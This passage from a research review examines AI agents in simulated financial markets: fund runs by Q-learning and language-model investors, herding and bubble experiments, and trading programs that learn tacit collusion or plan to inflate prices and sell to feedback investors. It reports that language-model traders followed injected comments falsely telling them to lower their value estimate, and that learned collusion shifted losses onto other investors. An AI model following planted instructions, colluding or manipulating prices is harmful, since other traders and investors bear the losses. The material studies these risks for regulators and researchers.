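Recovery is harder when the other investors redeem. If they all stay, one successful episode pays 2 and raises the investor's estimate from 0.94 to 1.05, so the investor goes back to staying. If they all redeem, the same success pays 1.31 and raises the estimate to only 0.98. Investors' estimates also tend to fall together, because a default hits everyone who stayed.

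Denrell shows that the bias disappears in the long run for a learner that averages all its results, because each new result counts for less and less. A Q-learning investor with a fixed learning rate of 10 per cent gives the latest result the same weight throughout training. A run of defaults late in training therefore does as much damage as an early one, and by then the investor rarely explores. This fits what Anand and colleagues observed at θ = 0.8: investors first learned to stay, then drifted back towards redeeming.

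### What the investors did

The researchers tested 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1. They trained the 30 Q-learning investors from scratch 25 times. For all 30 language-model investors, they used DeepSeek's R1-0528 model from 2025. Each investor was a separate call to the model with the same written description of the game. They repeated this three times, with the model's randomness setting at zero.

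| Strength θ | Theory | Q-learning, no default risk | Q-learning, default risk | Language model, with or without default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (below 0.5) | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| Intermediate (0.5 to 0.77) | All redeem or all stay | All redeem below about 0.56; all stay above | All redeem | Some redeem; fewer do as θ rises |
| Strong (above 0.77) | All stay | All stay | All redeem up to about 0.85 | All stay |

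The run on a strong fund therefore happened only with default risk. The main chart in the researchers' ECB article uses that version (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*). The researchers call the outcome "lose-lose" because at θ = 0.8 the investors all took 1 when they could have averaged 1.60 by staying. In studies of pricing, by contrast, Q-learning programs have learned to keep prices high together, which benefits all of them.

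Without default risk, the Q-learning investors switched at the point that would make sense if each expected the others to choose by coin toss. They did so in every training run, which makes them easier to predict than one would expect from theory alone.

### Why identical language models disagreed

The language model handled the arithmetic well. At θ = 0.6, for example, it correctly calculated in its written reasoning that the break-even point was 20 other redemptions. The investors differed over how many redemptions to expect. Some stayed because they reasoned that everyone would see the benefit of staying. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to be cautious, treated both actions as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to make identical models reason differently.

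The researchers found this pattern by having another language model read the reasoning and sort it into categories. They gave that model a list of standard categories from game theory, so the results unsurprisingly fit them. The split in the decisions does not depend on the sorting or on whether the written reasoning is accurate.

The investors no longer split in how they reasoned when the researchers hid θ and gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of it. All 30 reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and total redemptions closely matched theory. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed.

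This complicates the worry about common-model risk. Here agents with the same model and information acted differently, whereas in Wang and Saxena's simulation one fake headline made 400 agents sell together. A likely reason is that the headline gave a clear reason to sell, while an intermediate θ gives good reasons for both choices. Sharing a model may therefore matter most when one response to the news seems obvious.

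Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement shows the model was reasoning strategically rather than reciting known solutions. The evidence for this is mixed, because with private readings the model explicitly identified the game as a "global game" in some of its reasoning, naming the branch of economic theory that the prediction comes from. A model that recognises a textbook problem may do worse in a market that doesn't match one.

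### How much depends on the settings

The Q-learning investors' tendency to run depended on how much they could lose in a default. The researchers let investors who stayed recover up to 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, and lowered the payoff from success to keep the average the same. With a recovery of 0.75, the point at which investors switched to staying fell by about 0.2, and they no longer ran on strong funds. Under the update rule, each default now lowered an investor's estimate by less, so at θ = 0.8 it would take 12 defaults in a row, instead of five, to push an estimate of 1.60 below 1.

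Slower learning also helped. At θ = 0.8, investors with lower learning rates took longer to drift back to redeeming, and the slowest learners hardly did so within 500,000 episodes. The researchers think both changes only delay the problem, because defaults keep occurring as long as training continues.

The run also got worse when all investors could redeem and the fund could run out of money. The Q-learning investors then redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.95. Redeeming had become risky too, because investors who redeemed too late got nothing, but anyone who stayed through a mass withdrawal was certain to get nothing.

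The researchers also tested the language model with different wordings of the task. Presenting it as a story without equations made no significant difference, but removing any mention of funds or investors led to fewer redemptions at intermediate θ. The researchers suggest that mentioning money may bring out caution the model learned from training on human feedback, but they did not test this. If so, a firm could change how likely its agents are to run just by rewording an instruction.

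### From the game to real funds

Anand and colleagues argue mainly that an AI system's architecture, meaning the way it turns information into decisions, matters for financial stability alongside the state of the economy. The experiment supports this within the game, where the only difference was the kind of investor. They do not forecast runs on real funds, and applying the Q-learning result to such funds requires several further assumptions.

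The investors in the game learned only from their own payoffs, but a real investor who has left a fund can usually still look up how it performed. A firm could use those figures to correct its estimate of the payoff from staying, so a bad streak would cause only a temporary withdrawal. The researchers justify the decline in exploration by the cost of training, but trying an unpopular action costs little in a simulator. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik, one of the four researchers, recommends adjusting how such programs learn and keeping people involved.

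However, monitoring by each firm might not be enough. At θ = 0.8, if all the others redeem, a firm that also redeems receives 1 instead of the 1.05 it would get by staying. A firm that checked only its own results would see almost nothing wrong, although the investors as a group had lost far more. At θ = 0.7, redeeming would even be the right response if everyone else withdrew.

Firms guard their trading methods closely, so it is hard to tell how many are exposed to this problem. According to the ECB article, algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure covers many kinds of program and does not show how many use anything like Q-learning to decide when to leave a fund. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how firms train them.

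The game also leaves out many features of real funds. A fund with many investments seldom loses everything, and the test with partial recovery suggests that this matters a great deal. Real investors differ in size and can change their minds as events unfold. Funds can temporarily stop redemptions or charge investors who leave. Kazinnik lists such tools, and markets that mix different kinds of AI, as subjects for future research.

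She also calls language models the safer choice if the main goal is financial stability, but other experiments give reason to doubt this. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven language models in a simulated bank with 15 depositors who could withdraw in any of 12 rounds. The bank would have survived if they had kept their money in it, but it failed in 77 per cent of the simulations, and with four of the models it failed every time.

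The two results are compatible. Fu and colleagues designed the bank so that its survival depended on what depositors did, which resembles the intermediate range in the fund game, where language models also redeemed. Their method may also have added to the failures, because each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing and the program then drew the action at random. A depositor that stated just 10 per cent in every round would have a 72 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point.

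The simulated bank's rules also made a large difference. When depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to staying, and had to give notice before leaving, the failure rate fell from 77 to 26 per cent. Deposit insurance had a similar effect in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), where 81.3 per cent of uninsured language-model depositors withdrew their money, compared with 34.5 per cent of insured ones.

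## Language models as traders in simulated markets

Investors in the fund game could only stay or leave. Traders in a market watch prices, which reflect other traders' actions, and their own orders move those prices. Several research teams have built small markets in which language models trade, and their results differ on whether these models make a market more or less volatile.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "herding". Traders herd when they make the same trades at the same time. They may be copying one another, or they may be reacting independently, but in the same way, to the same news. An AI agent that never copies others can still add to common-model risk if thousands of other agents run on similar models and read the same news.

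### A herding experiment repeated with language models

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. They gave the models an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

Eight traders trade an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each has a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70 per cent of the time. The traders take turns to buy one unit, sell one or do nothing, and everybody sees what they did. After each turn, a computerised market maker sets the price to the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. All traders say in advance what they would do with each signal, so the researchers can see whether the signal affects the decision.

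In the first version of the game, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price starts at 50, and two purchases raise it to about 84. If the third trader's signal is blue, it cancels out one of the purchases, so the trader should value the asset at 70 and sell, because the price is higher than that. In this version, traders always do best by following their own signals.

In the second version, the market maker assumes that most trades are random, so two purchases raise the price only to about 58. The third trader knows that the earlier buyers almost certainly had signals, so by the paper's formulas the asset is worth about 69 even to a trader with a blue signal. It is therefore profitable to herd and buy whatever the signal is, although other traders learn nothing about the third trader's signal from the purchase.

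| What the trader would do | Version 1: professionals | Version 1: models | Version 2: professionals | Version 2: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Not trade whatever the signal | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against either signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

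The model results are averages across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The models relied on their private signals more than the professionals did, and none followed the crowd in either version. When they ignored their signals in the first version, they traded against the crowd.

The models' written explanations suggest why, since in nearly two-thirds of them the model had valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 for white or 30 for blue. In one session, after a series of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, an agent chose to buy even on a blue signal because it still thought the asset was worth 30, although the sales suggested that several other traders had blue signals too.

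So the models resisted the crowd partly because they failed to learn from it. This cost them money in the second version, where herding would have been the best choice in 37 per cent of decisions.

### When the models did herd

Hansen and Lee then told the models whenever herding was the best choice. With this information, the models herded profitably in 47 per cent of decisions in the second version of the game, and their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The herding rate varied widely between models, from 75 per cent for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 to zero for Nova Pro.

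A trading firm would also adjust its agents to make more money, so the first set of results may overstate how independent real agents would be. But the researchers told their agents exactly when herding is profitable, which no firm could do.

Replacing the white and blue signals with green for good news and red for bad changed little. When the colours were swapped, so that red meant good news, Claude 3.5 traded against its signal every time, although the instructions explained the colours. Llama 3 often bought regardless of its signal. In a third version of the game, where the price never moved, herding rose from zero to 22 per cent of all four models' decisions, mostly because of Llama 3. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as before. Hansen and Lee suggest that agents could make similar mistakes if a shock changed what a familiar signal means.

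All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The computer also drew each trader's signal separately, a limitation of the design that newer models would not remove. Agents that read the same news feed would in effect share one signal. If they followed it 97 per cent of the time, nearly all of them would trade in the same direction without any copying. Hansen and Lee acknowledge this concern about shared models but leave it to other research.

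### A market of AI agents and random traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that react alike. The simulated market has one asset and runs for 100 rounds. The asset's fundamental value (what it is worth) starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66.

Some of the traders are agents that all run on the same language model. They see the current price, recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamental value. The others are noise traders, which buy and sell random amounts. A market maker quotes a bid and an ask around a reference price, which changes after each round:

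new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders.

The number δ (delta) sets the price impact. If 100 traders together buy 150 more shares than they sell, an average of 1.5 each, the price rises by 0.15 when δ is 0.1 and by 3 when δ is 2. A low δ represents a deep (liquid) market, and a high δ a thin one.

When the agents received accurate information, the price stayed closer to the fundamental value as the agents' share of the market increased. This happened with all three models tested. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

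The models that reacted more strongly to a wrong price left smaller gaps between the price and the fundamental value. For each unit the price was below the fundamental value, Gemini's orders rose by about 1.5 shares, Haiku's by 1.25 and Sonnet's by 1.15. Sonnet's caution left the largest gap, even though it scored highest of the three on general tests of ability.

Noise traders are an easy baseline to beat because they know nothing about the asset. Replacing them with almost any trader that buys when the price is too low would help. The experiment does not show whether language models do better than people or simple programs with the same information.

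### How market depth changes the result

The price rule also shows how the same agents could help in one market and do harm in another. Suppose the agents make up a share *s* of all traders, each buys λ (lambda) shares for every 1 by which the price is too low, and the noise traders' orders cancel out. Then

new gap = (1 − *s*δλ) × old gap.

The table starts with a price that is 20 too low and uses Haiku's λ of 1.25. A negative gap means the price is too high.

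| Market | Agents' share | Gap after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep (δ = 0.1) | 20% | 19.5 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Deep (δ = 0.1) | 100% | 17.5 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Thin (δ = 2) | 20% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Thin (δ = 2) | 100% | −30 | 45 | −67.5 |

In the deep market, more agents correct the price faster. In the thin market, a few agents correct it smoothly, but a market made up only of agents overshoots. They all buy at once and raise the price by 50 when it should have risen by 20, then all sell. As in the feedback formula for the flash crash, the swings grow because each response is larger than the price movement that caused it.

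The calculation shows that accurate information alone does not guarantee stability, although real agents would run out of cash or shares, and a language model might respond to the swings by trading less. Ross and colleagues do not report which δ they used or compare markets of different depth, so their encouraging result may not apply to thin markets. They mention that the agents also increased instability at its peak, but give no figures.

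### When better models make a market riskier

The paper's title refers to a different danger, which appears when the information is wrong. In a second set of runs, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the fundamental value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the agents to use a lower figure. If the displayed estimate was 120, an agent that believed the comments would value the asset at between 92 and 96 and sell at 100.

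This reversed the earlier result, and the gap between price and value grew with the agents' share of the market. When all the traders were agents, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. With harmless, mixed comments, every order the agents placed had pushed the price towards the fundamental value. With false comments, 68 per cent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, compared with 54 per cent from Haiku and 42 per cent from Sonnet.

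Sonnet, the most capable model, did worst, as the paper's title suggests. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and each setting was run only three times. The comments also included an instruction, so Sonnet may just have been better at following instructions. People given the same unanimous advice might have made the same mistake, but the experiment had no human traders.

The main evidence that better models behave more alike comes from a separate test without a market, in which Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that was a steady response to the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the remainders moved together for each pair of models.

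Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability had more closely related remainders. Depending on the test, the scores and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 48 to 58 per cent of the differences between pairs. Sharing a company made no statistically significant difference.

The similarity matters because independent errors cancel out and shared errors do not. If *N* models each have a remainder with variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ (rho), the variance of their average is

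(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first part but doesn't change the second. In the test, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Ten independent models would reduce the variance to 0.002, but ten models as similar as these would reduce it only to about 0.011.

Better models raise this floor only if their correlation rises by a larger factor than their variance falls. For example, weaker models with a correlation of 0.3 and a variance of 0.030 have a floor of 0.009. If better models have a correlation of 0.5, the floor rises to 0.0105 if their variance is 0.021, but falls to 0.0075 if it is 0.015. Ross and colleagues do not show how the variance changes with ability, so they have not established that the floor is higher for better models.

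The 21 correlations come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be. They are also open to other explanations. Weak models may give erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with any other model. Competent traders might also sensibly respond in similar ways to the price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions that varied between scenarios, so the remainder is not necessarily an error.

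The title's claim therefore holds if three conditions are met: the agents make up much of the market, they share wrong information, and better models respond to that information more uniformly without making much smaller errors. The market runs demonstrate the first two. The evidence for the third comes from the seven-model test, because each market run used only one language model and could not show what happens when different models trade together.

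Even so, the test weakens the case for buying models from more companies, which is often suggested as a way to reduce common-model risk. If capable models respond alike regardless of who makes them, counting suppliers will miss some of the risk. But in the fund-run experiment, identical models disagreed when the information supported both choices, which suggests this worry has limits.

### Two experiments on price bubbles

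In a bubble, traders pay more than an asset is worth, often because they expect to resell it at an even higher price. Two studies tested language models in nearly the same game, which economists developed in the 1980s to study bubbles among people. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found few bubbles, while *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found many.

Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5 per cent interest per round, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, averaging 0.7. At the end, every share is exchanged for 14 units of cash. Because 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 in interest, a share is worth 14 throughout the game. To do better than holding cash, anyone who pays more must resell at a higher price before the end or be lucky with dividends.

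In each round the traders submit orders, and a program picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. The agents also forecast prices and write notes to themselves for later rounds.

The table compares the two experiments. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference between the price and 14, calculated from the papers' figures for markets where all agents ran on the same model.

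| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 6 | 14 |
| Rounds | 30 | 20 |
| What the instructions say about value | Final payout is 14; agents can work out the rest | Value is exactly 14 at all times |
| Prices agents may offer | Whole numbers within a set range | Any positive whole number |
| Typical gap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Typical gap, GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
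| Largest typical gap | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The choice of models explains part of the difference. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, the typical gap was below 0.6 for six of the 14 models but above 10 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. A small version change could have a large effect, as Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 0.2. But newer versions did not always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly larger gap than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

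But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o took part in both experiments, and their gaps were about six times as large in the second. There is no obvious reason for the difference in the published instructions. Ouyang and Sui told their agents the exact value of a share, which should have made bubbles less likely. Henning and colleagues stated the value less plainly but repeatedly warned agents that a share bought for more than 14 might pay only 14 at the end.

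The rules on orders may have mattered more. Henning and colleagues limited how far an offer could be from the last price, which makes sudden jumps harder. Ouyang and Sui's instructions contain no such limit and show agents only the last three rounds of prices, which may encourage them to follow short trends. Chance may also have contributed. When Henning and colleagues mixed six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a clear bubble in the third. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

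The two papers also differ in their benchmarks. Henning and colleagues compared the models with people who played the same game in 19 markets. The average human price had a typical gap of about 21, far larger than that of any model in either experiment. Ouyang and Sui had no human players and counted every round with a price above 14 as part of a bubble. Together, the results suggest that some language models create bubbles, but smaller ones than people do in this game.

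Like human traders, Ouyang and Sui's agents were also more likely to sell after a gain and expected recent price rises to continue. After a rise of 10 per cent in one round, their forecasts for the next ten rounds were about 4 to 6 percentage points higher. When prices were above 14, the agents wrote more often in their notes about reselling the shares at a higher price, which suggests that at least some of them were buying shares they had assessed as overpriced.

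### Changing a bubble with a prompt

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged particular habits, giving every agent in a market the same instruction. The paper describes the results as scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1, so the figures are probably average prices. If so, the average price without any added instruction was about 17, or 3 above the shares' value.

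An instruction to follow price trends raised the average to 22.3, and one that encouraged the belief that "this time is different" raised it to 22.5. Telling agents to base their forecasts on fundamental value instead of past prices lowered it to 14.7, which removed about three-quarters of the excess. Making agents more loss-averse lowered it more, to 14.1.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require instructions of this kind in commercial trading agents. This would cost little, and the experiment shows that wording can matter a great deal. But the agents in the game knew exactly what a share was worth, which nobody knows in a real market. An instruction to trust an estimate of fundamental value would do harm if the estimate were wrong, and giving different firms' agents the same instruction could make them respond more alike. A firm that expected to profit from a bubble would also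 have a reason to weaken the instruction.

Mixing models also helped, but only partly. The typical gap fell from 10.3 to 7.3 when GPT-4o mini shared a market with another model. For Llama 3.1 70B it fell only from 10.7 to 10.0, and some steady models did worse in mixed markets. Having different suppliers was a poor guide to diversity. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 come from the same company but behaved very differently, so a regulator would learn more by testing how models trade than by counting their suppliers.

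### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched Project Logos in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank to build a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulation in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language-model agents. The rule-based managers should be a more demanding comparison than the noise traders in Ross and colleagues' market.

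The project will study how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time. It will also look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. According to the poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the project also aims to examine whether agents amplify shocks when markets are under stress and to explore ways of changing their behaviour. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report with its observations and measures of AI behaviour.

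At the end of August 2026, the project page still listed Logos as ongoing and contained no results. The public description does not include the names of the language models or how many different ones will trade together. Because Logos focuses on dividing up portfolios, it is better suited to studying whether agents gradually crowd into the same investments than to reproducing a crash that lasts a few minutes.

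## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to collude

The Q-learning investors' shared habits cost them money in the simulated fund, but in other markets, learning programs can settle into habits that increase all their profits at other people's expense. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement.

### How two sellers can collude without an agreement

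Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £20, including all expenses and a normal return for the owner. Every week 100 customers buy a kettle from the cheaper shop, if its price is £30 or less. If both shops charge the same, each gets half the customers.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £20 | £0 | £0 |
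| £30 | £30 | £500 | £500 |
| £29 | £30 | £900 | £0 |

The competitive price is £20, because at any higher price either shop could win all the customers by charging slightly less. The two shops' combined profit is highest at £30.

Shop A can gain £400 in a week by cutting its price from £30 to £29. But if shop B responds by charging £20 for the next two weeks, shop A earns nothing in those weeks, whatever it charges, and misses out on £1,000. Overall, the price cut loses it £600. If A expects this response, which economists call a punishment, it does better to stay at £30.

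This works only if B can see A's price and A cares about its future profits. A shop that is about to close would take the £900. It also gets harder with more sellers. If ten shops shared the customers at £30, each would earn £100 a week, and one that undercut the rest would gain £800. The others would have to punish it for more than eight weeks to make undercutting unprofitable.

### Experiments with pricing programs

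Much of the current research builds on a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors, who let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated product market. These programs adjust their estimate of each action's value towards the profit it brings. Dou, Goldstein and Ji write in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that the programs in that experiment kept profits high by punishing rivals that cut prices. Other researchers, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin in 2023, found high profits without the threat of punishment, although mostly with simpler programs.

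Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pricing agents built on language models. These agents also settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The paper first appeared in April 2024, so its figures come from models that are now out of date.

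### A market with informed speculators

Shops can see each other's prices, but traders in a financial market usually can't see who placed which order. Dou and Goldstein, of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, and Ji, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested whether programs could collude there anyway. In each period of their simulation, four groups trade a new asset, such as an option that is about to expire:

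- **Informed speculators** know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. In the main experiment there are two, both Q-learning programs.
- **Noise traders** buy or sell random amounts.
- **Steady investors** (the paper calls them "information-insensitive") ignore the news. They buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above.
- **A market maker** sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them. It sets the price so as to limit both its own holdings and the gap between the price and the asset's value.

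For example, suppose the asset is usually worth £100 but is worth £112 today, and every 100 shares that the speculators buy raise the price by £1. Leaving out the noise traders, the model's formulas give these results:

| What the speculators do | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 400 shares each | £108.00 | £1,600 each |
| They act as a cartel | 300 shares each | £106.00 | £1,800 each |
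| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 shares | £107.50 | £2,025 and £1,350 |

If there are *n* speculators and each share ordered moves the price by λ, each speculator orders (value − usual value) / ((*n* + 1)λ) when they compete and (value − usual value) / (2*n*λ) when they act as a cartel. The cartel's smaller orders move the price less, so its members make more on each share. As with the two shops, they all benefit from restraint, but each can gain at the others' expense by ordering more.

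The speculators in the simulation could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. For each order, they used the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price to choose one of 15 order sizes. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods.

To measure collusion, they scored the competitive profit as 0 and the full cartel profit as 1. In the example above, a profit of £1,750 would score 0.75.

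### Punishment triggered by prices

In a market with many steady investors and little noise trading, the speculators scored about 0.75 and earned profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

Several tests showed that punishment kept these profits high. When the researchers forced one speculator to place a larger order for one period, that speculator earned more and the other earned less. In the next period, both placed larger orders and earned less than usual.

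The speculators reacted in the same way when an unexpected order from the noise traders moved the price, because they could not tell who had placed it. An order of 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual size had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all produced similarly strong responses, which suggests that the speculators had learned a threshold. When the speculators had no information about the previous price, they could not detect a deviation, and the collusion disappeared.

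The programs contained no model of their rivals and no concept of punishment. Dou and colleagues explain how they could still learn this behaviour:

1. At first both speculators choose their orders at random. Large orders earn the most against a random opponent, so both programs rate them highly.
2. As random choices become rarer, both place large orders at the same time. Profits are disappointing, and the programs gradually lower their ratings for large orders.
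3. Eventually, small orders have the higher rating in periods that follow a modest price movement. Both speculators then place small orders, which cause another modest movement, so the situation repeats itself. The good profits raise the rating of small orders further.
4. After a strong price movement, large orders still have the higher rating, so both speculators place them. This has the effect of a punishment.

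### A shared learning bias

In a market with a lot of noise trading, the speculators also earned more than the competitive profit, but for a different reason. Suppose noise traders happen to buy 500 shares in the example above, which raises the price by another £5. The speculators then lose £400 each if they ordered 400 shares each, but make £300 each if they ordered 300. If noise traders sell 500 shares instead, the speculators make £3,600 each with the larger orders and £3,300 each with the smaller ones.

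After a few such losses, a program can permanently stop placing large orders. This is the hot stove effect, which also made investors leave the simulated fund. Here it makes both speculators trade cautiously, as members of a cartel would.

When the researchers forced one speculator to place a larger order in this market, it again earned more at the other's expense. But the other did not respond, and the first went back to its usual order in the next period. Either speculator could have made more money by trading more aggressively, but neither had learned this.

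The weight the programs gave to future profits also helps distinguish the two explanations. In the market with little noise, collusion increased with that weight, as one would expect if a threat sustained it. In the noisy market, the weight made almost no difference.

The researchers call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both cases the programs end up not acting aggressively, and that this benefits them in the long run.

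### Who loses, and what happens to the market

The table shows which route the speculators took in each market and who paid for their profits. The figures are averages in the model's own currency. The market maker roughly broke even throughout.

| Market | Route to collusion | Each speculator | Steady investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many steady investors, little noise | Punishment | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
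| Many steady investors, much noise | Learning bias | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many steady investors, extreme noise | Learning bias | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few steady investors | Learning bias | +0.54 | negligible | −1.08 |

Most of these profits come from knowing the asset's value, not from collusion. In the first market, each speculator earned 54, which is 10 per cent above the competitive level, so each would have earned about 49 without colluding.

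When there are few steady investors, punishment fails even if there is little noise trading. The market maker then focuses on working out the asset's true value from the orders it receives, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know. Their small orders are hard to distinguish from those of the noise traders, so a speculator can infer little from the price about what a rival has done.

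With many steady investors, collusion was weakest at intermediate levels of noise, where prices are too noisy for the programs to punish each other reliably but not noisy enough to create a strong learning bias. Goldstein (2026) says in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for an ECB conference, that the programs do not collude in this range. However, the original study found that profits there were still above the competitive level, though lower than at other noise levels.

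Whichever route the speculators took, more collusion meant lower liquidity and less informative prices. In the £112 example, the price rises two-thirds of the way from the usual value to the true value if the speculators compete, but only half of the way if they act as a cartel. People who rely on the price to judge what the asset is worth would then underestimate the effect of the news. As the number of speculators rose towards nine, they generally colluded less, and prices became more informative.

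### Whether such learning is too slow or too fragile to matter

One objection is that the programs learn far too slowly to collude in real markets, which change much faster than the programs can settle on a strategy. In experiments by Dou and colleagues, the programs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to do so. US stock exchanges are open for roughly 5.9 million seconds a year, so at one period per second the fastest case would take over three years and the slowest about 8,500. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need about 55,000 years to complete 20 million periods.

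Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before they use them. An entire experiment took at most six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores. But the speculators in these experiments learned together, whereas rival firms would train their programs separately, each against its own guess about the competition. One firm's program might therefore not have learned to respond to the punishments that the other's uses.

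Separate training does less to prevent the learning bias, because a program can learn to trade too cautiously on its own. But ordinary testing can expose this bias, since a firm that tried larger orders would find that they earn more and would have good reason to correct the program. Under price-triggered punishment, a firm has much less reason to change its program, because the punishment makes larger orders unprofitable.

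Collusion may also be fragile when the competitors differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises this doubt about AI agents, and *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) considers markets that they share with people. In the kettle example, a third shop charging £25 would take every customer from the two shops charging £30. Those two would have to match the lower price, and their threats would not work on an owner who ignored them.

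In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues avoid this problem by defining collusion as behaviour in which speculators earn more than they would under competition and each could gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the terminology that Calvano and his co-authors use. Brown's objection matters a great deal in court, but the label does not change how much the investors in the table lose.

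The study is a proof of concept. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had invited Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it. Goldstein argues that experiments on programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because a program doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. Even so, the study's simulated market has only a handful of informed traders, all with perfect information about an asset that disappears after one period.

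### Speculators that plan ahead

The programs in the collusion study react to past results. The same three researchers have also tested programs with a planning module, which estimates how an order placed now will change the market later. Dou (2026) presented this work in March in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, and Knowledge at Wharton (2026) covered it for a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

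The market in this study also contains feedback investors, who buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen. Arbitrageurs bet against prices that look wrong, but they have limited means. The speculators profit from the feedback investors as follows (the prices are only an illustration):

1. Good news raises an asset's value from £100 to £110. The speculators know this and buy heavily at the same time, paying £107 on average.
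2. Their buying pushes the price to £113, which is more than the asset is worth.
3. Feedback investors notice the rise and start buying, which pushes the price to £120. The arbitrageurs sell, but they don't have enough money to stop the rise.
4. The speculators sell to the feedback investors at an average of £116, making £9 a share.
5. The price falls back to £110, and feedback investors who bought at £118 have lost £8 a share.

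Speculators can also run the scheme in reverse, driving the price too low after bad news and then buying. In slides for the ECB conference, Goldstein (2026) calls the final stage a "crash-like reversal".

Dou gives two reasons why this plan is harder to sustain than holding back on orders. Once the price has reached £120, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so the plan tends to fail when the most money is at stake. If a speculator deviates before a large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish it.

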